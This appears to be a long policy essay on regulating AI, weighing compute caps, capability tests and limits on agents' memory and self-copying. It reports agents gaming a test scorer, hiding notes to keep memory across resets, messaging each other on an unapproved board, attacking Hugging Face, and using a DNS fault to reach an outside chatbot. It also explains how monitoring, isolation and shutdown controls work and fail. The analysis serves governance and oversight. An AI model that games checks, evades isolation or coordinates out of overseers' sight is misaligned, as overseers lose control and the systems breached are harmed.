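An agent might be able to hide notes in a customer's files, and do so in one run out of a thousand when it can save files, but work on a machine where it cannot save them. Testers have to estimate from the agent's behaviour whether it can hide notes and how often it does, but an inspector can check the machine's settings to see whether the agent can save files there.

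A feature limit controls what a system is allowed to do. It deliberately doesn't change what the system is able to do, and it changes what the system tends to do only indirectly, for instance if developers stop training agents to use a feature they may no longer offer.

Operators can withhold an agent's permission to contact other agents by telling it not to, or by running it on a network that blocks those messages. Blocking the messages is much stronger, because an agent with a tendency to disobey can ignore an instruction, but it must also be able to find a flaw in the network to get a message through.

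What a model tends to do can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into the computers around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. The model presumably still knew how to hack, so its tendency changed rather than its ability.

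A low tendency to break out gives less protection when a company runs many agents. Suppose 1% of agents would try to break out, and better instructions reduce this to 0.01%. A company running 20,000 agents would then expect two attempts instead of 200, but it would still have an 86% chance of at least one. If the first agent to get out can help the others, one attempt may be enough.

### Intelligence without memory, and copying without intelligence

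A highly intelligent system might forget everything at the end of each session and be unable to copy itself. Feature limits would allow it, although it could do great harm in a single session. If it can only exchange text with a user, it can store memories only with that user, however intelligent it is. If it can write files, it could leave notes for its next session, and it might guess where that session would look, since both run on the same weights. The objection that a capable system can regain a missing feature therefore applies to this system only if it can write files.

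The opposite case occurred on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* explains that the worm broke into machines through flaws in common utility programs. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, out of just over 60,000 then on the internet. It may therefore have reached almost one in ten.

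University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. It wasted computing power and staff time but did no permanent damage. GAO concluded, however, that a few changes to the program could have made it far more harmful.

The internet worm could not plan or learn. *The internet worm*, an analysis in NASA's archive of technical reports, attributes the worm's range of attacks to "a knowledgeable insider", so the intelligence behind them was that of the worm's author. A limit on AI capability would not have applied to such a program, but a ban on releasing self-copying programs would.

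Morris was the first person convicted of a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the losses he caused. But no rule could stop the worm once he had released it, and it took over machines without permission despite having no intelligence. A limit on copying can therefore fail even when a system's capability is low, and whether it holds depends largely on how well people have secured their computers.

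A system with both intelligence and the ability to copy itself would be harder to stop than a system with only one of them. Defenders could shut out Morris's worm by repairing a fixed set of flaws, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out new attacks as it spread. A capability limit would make the copies less inventive. A feature limit would stop operators from giving the system machines to spread to, but the system could evade that limit by breaking into machines itself. The objection that a capable system can regain a missing feature is therefore strongest for systems like this one.

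### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI incident that Sanders and Casar cited in support of their bill is the best evidence so far on whether agents will regain features their developer withheld. OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on difficult hacking tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

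For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

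Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly assumed it would also check how they had found them. This fits Arbital's account fairly well, because the agents could not succeed in the intended way and turned to others.

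The incident directly supports the first premise of the objection. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as a form of memory and other agents noticed it. During the tests, some of the agents' machines reset, which returned those agents' memory to an earlier state. Messages on the board survived the resets, and agents apparently began to back up their notes there.

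The board also let work continue after an agent's time ran out. About ten hours into the work, the agent that had started it passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

Copies of the same model also tended to have the same ideas. Two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, and METR believes the second did not get the idea from the first. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were running the same model on similar tasks. So a system that forgets everything may have less trouble finding its predecessor's notes than Das and colleagues' results suggest.

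Removing the agents' memory worked only briefly. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the affected service on 6 July, but agents had a new one by the afternoon of 8 July, less than a day after the earliest runs that METR examined.

The evidence for the second premise, about copying, is much weaker. The agents had little reason to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already started so many of them. The incident also doesn't show that capable agents can escape from any network. These agents all had permission to use the same internal service for another purpose, so they were not fully sealed off.

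It also does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, where fewer tasks are impossible and more safeguards are on. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of contacting one another came from its training models to work in approved teams. If so, different training might weaken the habit. Over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted on the board around that time soon joined the attack, but a few agents declined on ethical grounds.

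The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they gave a misleading picture. The basic counts are more reliable than the descriptions of motive, because METR had the original messages and could trace most of them to the agents that wrote them.

During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and working together sometimes led to confusion and conflict. Still, METR thinks they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. A capability test of one isolated agent would not have shown this.

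### Rules for companies and their computers

Supporters of feature limits can reply that the law would bind companies and their infrastructure, whatever the model's goals. For example, a law could require a company to keep isolated agents from communicating, and an unapproved message board would count as a breach by the company.

This is a good answer to the claim that feature limits are pointless. Even on the objection's own reasoning, a limit can hold if the system's surroundings block every route to the missing feature, and companies control much of those surroundings. But OpenAI already wanted its agents to work separately and failed to keep them apart. A legal duty would help only if it led the company to do something it would otherwise have neglected.

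Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance, so they fixed the flaws they knew of and let testing resume. A security alert on 19 July finally led to the discovery. A duty to tell someone with the power to stop the tests about unapproved communication might have prevented the attack.

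The law could also have required monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. With hindsight, the company estimates that the programs' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring is a better safeguard than an instruction that the agents could ignore, though it works only while models write down the reasoning that matters.

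No legal duty would have revealed the flaws that the agents exploited, because some were unknown even to the software's makers. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests since the incident, but a network that contains this year's agents may not contain later ones. Zero Energy, for example, held against GPT-5.6 Sol but not against the Astra models. To judge whether a company's isolation is strong enough, an inspector therefore needs a capability test that shows how good the company's agents are at hacking.

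Arbital recommends letting an AI take only actions on an approved list, because a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. A law on memory could likewise let agents write only to named places that the operator inspects or erases, instead of forbidding "memory" in general. The earlier draft that would allow an AI system to install models only on assigned machines takes the same approach. However, OpenAI's agents built their message board on a service they were allowed to use. An approved list must therefore specify what an agent may do with each service, and someone has to check that the service permits nothing else.

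The reply is weakest where no company controls the system. A person who runs an open model at home can give it whatever memory and permissions they like. The law can punish someone who releases a self-copying agent, as it punished Morris, but by then the agent may have spread.

### What memory and tools add to the same weights

Capability limits have a matching weakness, because memory, tools and other parts of the scaffold affect what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured this with five models and three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second had it make a full plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

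On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, or by 14 points if they are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only four to six points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so not all of the difference came from how the scaffolds organised the work. The difference in tools matters little for a regulator, because whoever deploys the model can change the tools as well.

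Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The results did not support this, but other evidence does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports that a Chinese model's performance on programming and command-line tasks held up well when its developers changed only the scaffold. The effect is therefore real but uneven, and nobody can yet predict its size from a model's general ability.

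Memory accounts for some of the largest gains. *AutoMem* (2026) improved the way an agent kept notes while playing three computer games, without changing its weights. The agent's progress rose from 25% to 47% in Crafter, from 7.5% to 27.5% in MiniHack, and from 0.4% to 1.6% in NetHack, where it still did very poorly. With better notes, a model with 32 billion weights also beat one with 72 billion that used a standard scaffold. This comparison doesn't show whether the smaller model would still win if both had good notes.

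*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) compares memory and model size more directly. The researchers had an agent estimate a battery's internal properties by running simulations and adjusting its guesses over 15 rounds. They tested three sizes of model from the same family, then removed the largest model's memory of earlier rounds.

| Model | Memory of earlier rounds | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | yes | 30.1% |
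| 14 billion weights | yes | 4.0% |
| 32 billion weights | yes | 3.3% |
| 32 billion weights | no | 32.9% |

Without its memory, the largest model did slightly worse than a model less than a quarter of its size. A ban on memory would have limited capability in this experiment, although it covered only eight cases and the task depends on learning from earlier guesses. The memory lasted only for a single job, so a rule against keeping information between sessions would not have removed it.

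Gains are often smaller. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment in which long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to an agent's score and better tools added 3.3, while new standing instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested agents on simulated delivery work and other tasks, and found that memory helped only when it was well organised. Less selective memories could give the agent outdated or barely relevant information. So a regulator can't assume that memory adds a fixed amount to a model's score.

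Testing each model with the best available scaffold would help, but a better scaffold might appear a month later, and the approved weights could then exceed the limit without further training. Regulators could also approve a model only with the features it had when tested, so that a company could sell a model without lasting memory but would need a new test before adding it. The rules would have to require whoever adds the memory to request that test, and this is often not the company that trained the model.

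## Enforcement compared in three cases

Whether an AI system can regain a feature that its developer withheld depends heavily on who controls the machines around it. A limit that works in one company's data centre may do nothing on a private computer. Suppose a government has to enforce its rules in three situations:

- A developer trains a large model in a data centre, using 10²⁶ operations.
- A company sells an agent service that runs on rented servers, like the agent in the first section.
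- Someone runs a published model at home on a single chip. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's trial, needs only one A100.

The government could choose among four rules. A compute cap would forbid training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A capability test would forbid any system that scored above a limit on a set of hacking tasks. A replication limit would bar AI systems from installing or starting models on machines their operator had not assigned to them, and would require the operator to set a maximum number of instances. A memory limit would let systems keep information between sessions only in places the operator can read and erase.

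| Situation | Rule | Whom to watch | What an inspector could see | What cheating costs | Lawful activity affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Compute cap | data-centre owners, chip suppliers | chips, electricity use, hours run | hiding thousands of chips | large but harmless models |
| Training run | Capability test | the developer | scores of partly trained versions | little: a weak scaffold lowers the score | models for defending networks |
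| Training run | Replication limit | the developer | network settings, job records | falsifying records, or an agent breaking out | little |
| Training run | Memory limit | the developer | files and services that agents can write to | little: many services can hold a note | training itself, unless exempt |
| Hosted agent | Compute cap | whoever trained the model | where the weights came from | nothing: the service trains no model | none |
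| Hosted agent | Capability test | the company and its model supplier | the product's score on one day | little: the company can improve the scaffold later | agents with good tools |
| Hosted agent | Replication limit | the company and its cloud provider | permissions, instance counts, bills | falsifying records that the cloud provider also holds | agents that rent servers as demand grows |
| Hosted agent | Memory limit | the company | stored notes, retention settings | little: customers' files can hold notes | products that learn in ways nobody can read |
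| Published model | Compute cap | the developer, before publication | training records | hiding the original training run | large open models |
| Published model | Capability test | the developer, before publication | scores before publication | little: anyone can train the model further | open models with useful skills |
| Published model | Replication limit | everyone with a suitable chip | nothing until copies spread | minutes of programming | almost none |
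| Published model | Memory limit | everyone with a suitable chip | nothing without searching private computers | nothing | home-made assistants |

Of the four rules, the compute cap is the easiest to enforce on the training run, and the replication limit is the easiest to enforce on the hosted agent. On the home computer, only the two rules that bind the developer before publication have much effect.

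### Counting a training run

A developer who wanted to secretly break the compute cap could spread its chips over several sites, but someone would still have to sell it the chips and supply the electricity. Counting the operations is harder than finding the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, that the law would have to specify what counts as training. For example, runs often fail partway and restart from a saved version, and developers use older models to generate training data for new ones. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on training and another 4 × 10²⁴ on generating the data. The run would break the cap only if the law counted the operations used to generate the data.

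A model that keeps learning after release makes this worse, because all the computing its customers use might then count as training. A rule that froze the weights between approved versions would avoid the problem, so this limit on one kind of memory would make a compute cap easier to enforce.

Capability tests are weakest during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's abilities are hardest to determine then, and that some may be indeterminate until training ends. They also warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. By contrast, the company can't avoid knowing how much computing it has paid for.

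Limits on features are poorly suited to training runs. Training stores information, so a memory limit needs an exemption for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on starting huge numbers of instances. The replication limit would allow them because the developer's own software starts them on the developer's own machines. It would therefore not slow the creation of a more capable model.

### What a company can stop

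A hosted agent can't produce a word without its company's servers, so the company has a good deal of control over it. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the July incident, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses during research, internal use, and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the document in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm.

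OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A sandbox restricts what each model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary surrounds the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, when a job requests more output from a model, the servers running the model check whether the job still has permission. They block the request if someone has ordered the job to stop, or if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. OpenAI is working to remove the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the servers briefly store earlier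 permissions.

This is good evidence that an operator can obey a limit on running instances. The check happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. An inspector could test it by ordering a stop and timing how long it takes. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models. The company's public services have separate ways to shut down a model.

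Deciding to stop an AI agent can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a search task during training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that had reached vulnerable servers could have made a chain of two to five copies in two and a half hours.

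OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers. Its software now automatically stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A law could require such automatic stops, and requiring them would matter more than reducing the 35 seconds.

Control Room can only stop OpenAI's servers from running OpenAI's models. If an agent had already installed a different model on someone else's server, that model would keep running. Halting an agent's output also does not delete the notes it has left behind.

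OpenAI's control also loosens when its staff start using a model in their work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's source code and internal Slack messages, so the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training and on monitoring. An inspector could still check which machines each agent may use, but could no longer rely on the model being offline and would have to judge whether the monitoring worked.

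Monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for it rather than charging customers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasts will depend partly on market pressure. A competitor could save money by skipping the monitoring, which is a reason to require it by law. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. Inspectors could ask to see the documents but would still need to test the barriers described in them.

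Enforcing the memory limit on the same service is harder. An inspector can read the official notes but would also have to examine every other service the agent can write to, like the one that held the message board in July. For replication, the cloud company's bill provides an independent check.

Several firms may share control of one hosted agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, firms that host models, firms that sell AI products, and users to secure the systems each controls. For the replication limit, the main duty would fall on the firm that holds the cloud account, since it decides how many machines the agent can rent. If the duty fell only on the model's developer, the account holder would have no obligation, even though it is best able to comply.

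### Models nobody can recall

OpenAI can withdraw one of its hosted models by refusing to run it. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy, but not the copies on other people's computers. Control Room offers no way to withdraw those copies, because their owners also control the servers that run them.

A developer could publish an extremely capable model and comply fully with the memory and replication limits, because a weights file by itself does not keep notes or start copies. The person who downloads the model then adds the scaffold, the notes folder and the network connection at home, where no inspector is present.

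Limits on capability and compute can act earlier. A cap on training compute could prevent the model from existing, and a capability test could stop its publication. Both have the weaknesses already described, such as distillation and tests that miss a skill, and neither helps with models that are already public. But of the four rules, only these can keep a dangerous model off private computers. Much of the case for feature limits is that they are easier to enforce, which is no longer true once anyone can download the system.

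However, people who run published models often rent the chips, and enforcement is then much more like the hosted case than the home computer case. The number of people this enforcement reaches depends on how large a machine a dangerous model needs.

### Capable models on small machines

Rules on large-scale computing are based on the assumption that dangerous models need a lot of it. In his Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm. He expects it to hold less well as smaller models improve, people learn to enhance them cheaply, developers publish more of them, and training spreads across machines in different locations.

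In 2024, Kembery cited an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. He calculated that, at that rate, training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029. He warned that progress might stall, but models have since copied themselves from a single chip or run on cheap television boxes, which is the kind of development he had in mind.

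The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues shows how quickly this could affect a compute cap. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is newer and faster than the A100, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over what people could train. The limit would therefore fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after about two and a half years.

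Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

A government that caps training before anyone has built a dangerous model can leave people free to run existing models. Once a dangerous model exists, Scher and colleagues say, the government must also control running it, which is far more invasive. A person can run a model on a machine too weak to train it.

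The trend towards smaller capable models also weakens feature limits. When a capable model moves from a company's servers to a private chip, the company's controls over memory and copying no longer apply. Smaller models are therefore a reason to doubt compute caps, but not to prefer feature limits. If anything, they make it more urgent to act while the most dangerous systems still need a data centre.

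Kembery describes how limits on large models could slow the spread of small ones. AI models that automate research might find methods that sharply reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, so progress with large models could make small ones dangerous sooner. A compute cap might delay this even after some dangerous models are small enough to fall below it.

### Koonin's three constraints

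Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within a country but can't do much to prevent its development worldwide. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives three reasons: compliance is hard to verify, countries follow their own interests, and AI has too many beneficial uses for restraint to last.

He compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require special materials and large plants, and for biological weapons, companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks AI development gives inspectors nothing equivalent to look for. He says that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented machines looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

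Koonin's example is a fairly small training run. Training the model in that example on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 84 A100s for a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need more than a hundred times as many A100s for the same period. A cluster of that size is visible, although an outsider would still have to find out what it was computing. Koonin is right about small runs, and his argument becomes stronger as they produce more capable models, but he overstates it for the largest runs.

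Feature limits are also hard to verify abroad. Permissions and stored notes have no physical signature, so they are even harder to detect than a training run. Feature limits are easier to enforce within a country. A rule on whether a hosted agent may rent servers concerns how a company operates, and Koonin himself would require companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine. Adding agents' permissions to those records would be a small change.

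Koonin argues that countries act out of self-interest, keeping agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and breaking them otherwise. His main example is climate policy, where emissions have repeatedly exceeded what governments promised. He expects compliance with AI agreements to be worse because AI also brings military power, and because democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.

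A ban on releasing self-spreading AI comes closest to avoiding this constraint. A country would give up little by obeying, since its own networks would be exposed to anything that escaped. Its companies could still build more capable models, so the rule would not create the disadvantage that Koonin fears. An intelligence agency might still want a self-spreading program as a weapon, and would have good reason to keep it secret. A country would give up more by obeying limits on memory, because a military planning system or a commercial assistant may work much better if it remembers.

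The third constraint is domestic politics. Koonin argues that restricting AI development means asking people to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, so doctors and farmers would oppose it along with software companies. A compute cap would face all of this opposition, and a ban on uncontrolled replication would face very little. A memory limit would be somewhere in between, and a strict one would inconvenience customers every day.

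Koonin favours agreements on a few specific dangers over a broad treaty, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He chose these because the harm is severe, the beneficial uses are few and verification is somewhat easier. Uncontrolled replication is not on his list, but it meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third. Cloud companies could screen customers as DNA synthesis companies screen orders, but this would not detect an AI that copies itself onto machines it has broken into.

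### What rival states could verify

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was obeying a shared rule. What they could learn would depend on whether they let in each other's inspectors.

| Rule | Visible from outside the country | Visible to inspectors inside |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | large clusters, chip sales, electricity use | whether chips are training a model or running one |
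| Capability test | abilities of models that the rival publishes or sells abroad | scores of the models the rival presents |
| Replication limit | copies that spread across the border | permissions and records at the time of the visit |
| Memory limit | almost nothing | notes in the systems the rival presents |

The compute cap is the most practical of the four between rivals because each side could gather its own evidence about the other. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to have little trust in each other, so they design their treaty around independent checks by both. They think inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chips' software. The chips would also still exist under the treaty, so a country that openly withdrew could quickly resume training.

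Capability tests reveal much less about a rival's secret systems. Anyone can test a published model, as Palisade did with the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. But a rival could submit an older or weaker version of an unpublished model, and no government is likely to hand over the weights of a military system to prove that the system lacks a capability.

A breach of the replication limit might become visible when copies appeared on the other country's machines. By then the harm would have begun, and investigators might struggle to tell who had released the copies, especially if they ran a published model. Inspectors could examine an agent's permissions before anything escaped, but its operator could change them seconds after the inspectors left. An operator could evade the memory limit in the same way, and no copies would appear elsewhere to reveal the breach.

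Proposals to restrict self-improvement face similar difficulties. Scientists from several countries, meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called in 2024 for a red line under which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). An auditor could check a company's records for that approval, but a rival state would see only that a data centre was in use, whether or not a person had approved the work. Enforcing the red line between states would probably also require a limit on computing power.

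### Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

Some proposals don't choose strictly between regulating capability and regulating features. Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing them well). In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes placing the heaviest legal burden on systems that have all three to a high degree.

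Their developers and operators would be strictly liable, meaning a victim could claim compensation without proving negligence. They would also be jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible firm. In some cases, individuals could face criminal charges. A company could avoid the strictest liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but narrow, so ordinary rules would still apply.

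The three products in the first section would no longer be treated the same, although they run on the same model. The chat service only answers questions, so its company could argue that the service is passive. The company selling the agent that takes on long jobs and rents its own servers could not make that argument. Companies would have a financial reason to sell the chat service and to hesitate before selling the agent.

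Licensing would follow once a regulator existed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Action Summit Tool AI Explainer V5* (2025) compares similar tiers, with stricter standards for riskier systems, to the five classes in US drug law. In Aguirre's top tier, developers would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before building a system. He also says governments should ban the development of some systems outright, including those that replicate and evolve, improve themselves autonomously or are meant to escape confinement. His plan therefore includes feature limits as well as capability tiers.

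Hard limits on computing power would back up the tiers. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total to produce an output, including those used in training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. The first limit is about what 100,000 A100s could perform in a year, and the second is the combined speed of about 320,000 A100s. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing the computations that contributed to each output. If regulators could do this reliably, the computing used for a teacher model would probably count towards the total for a student model trained on its answers, which would close a gap in ordinary compute caps.

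These limits are generous. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematics problem, Navier–Stokes. Under Aguirre's speed limit, a team of that size could use the equivalent of about 32 A100s per agent. The total limit is also a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaty. Aguirre intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence and leaves most other dangers to liability and licensing.

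Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop unless it regularly received permission for another block of computing. Withholding permission would switch off the model, much as withholding a chemical they needed stopped the weakened χ1776 bacteria from growing. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. The feature could extend some control to published models, but only on chips where it was switched on.

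Aguirre admits that faster chips and better methods would make the caps harder to maintain, and that people would object to the surveillance. A more basic weakness is that the tiers depend on properties that others can change after release. A developer could publish a capable, general model without a scaffold and describe it as passive, and someone else could add one and make it autonomous in an afternoon. The law could hold that person liable, but a hobbyist could never pay for a large disaster, and a court would still have to decide how autonomous, general and intelligent the system had been.

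### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers, regardless of their models' properties. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. An accountant could check most of this without running a hacking test or counting operations, although someone would have to decide which research qualified.

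AI companies have been compared with banks. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's products can suddenly become risky because of what the bank does elsewhere, so regulators supervise the whole firm. An AI company can likewise become riskier without training a new model, for example by changing its model's scaffold, leaking a training method or dismissing the staff who monitor its agents.

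Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would help with regulating memory and replication. Suppose a covered company gives its assistant permanent notes, or lets its agent rent servers. Under a rule on models, the company could argue that it needs no new approval because the weights are the same. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the law would not need to define what counts as a new model, because the company might have to report any major decision that could substantially increase its systems' abilities or the risk of severe harm, however it described the change.

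The approach could also cover systems that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses its own powerful model to make money on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the software and strategies the company combines with the model, which a test of the model alone would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to particular duties. The possible duties range from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants, and a government could include limits on what agents may do.

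A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognise this tactic, as they do in banking and labour law, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. Koonin raises a harder problem with bank-style supervision. Banks need charters and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model.

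The approach is weakest against dangerous systems that smaller organisations can build or run. A start-up that sold the rented-server agent might spend far less than $1 billion a year, even if its model came from a company above the threshold. The owner of a downloaded model might spend nothing on research at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their plan would not be enough on its own if highly dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. Restrictions on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. If those abilities did spread, they think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified, probably with the help of the most advanced AI models.
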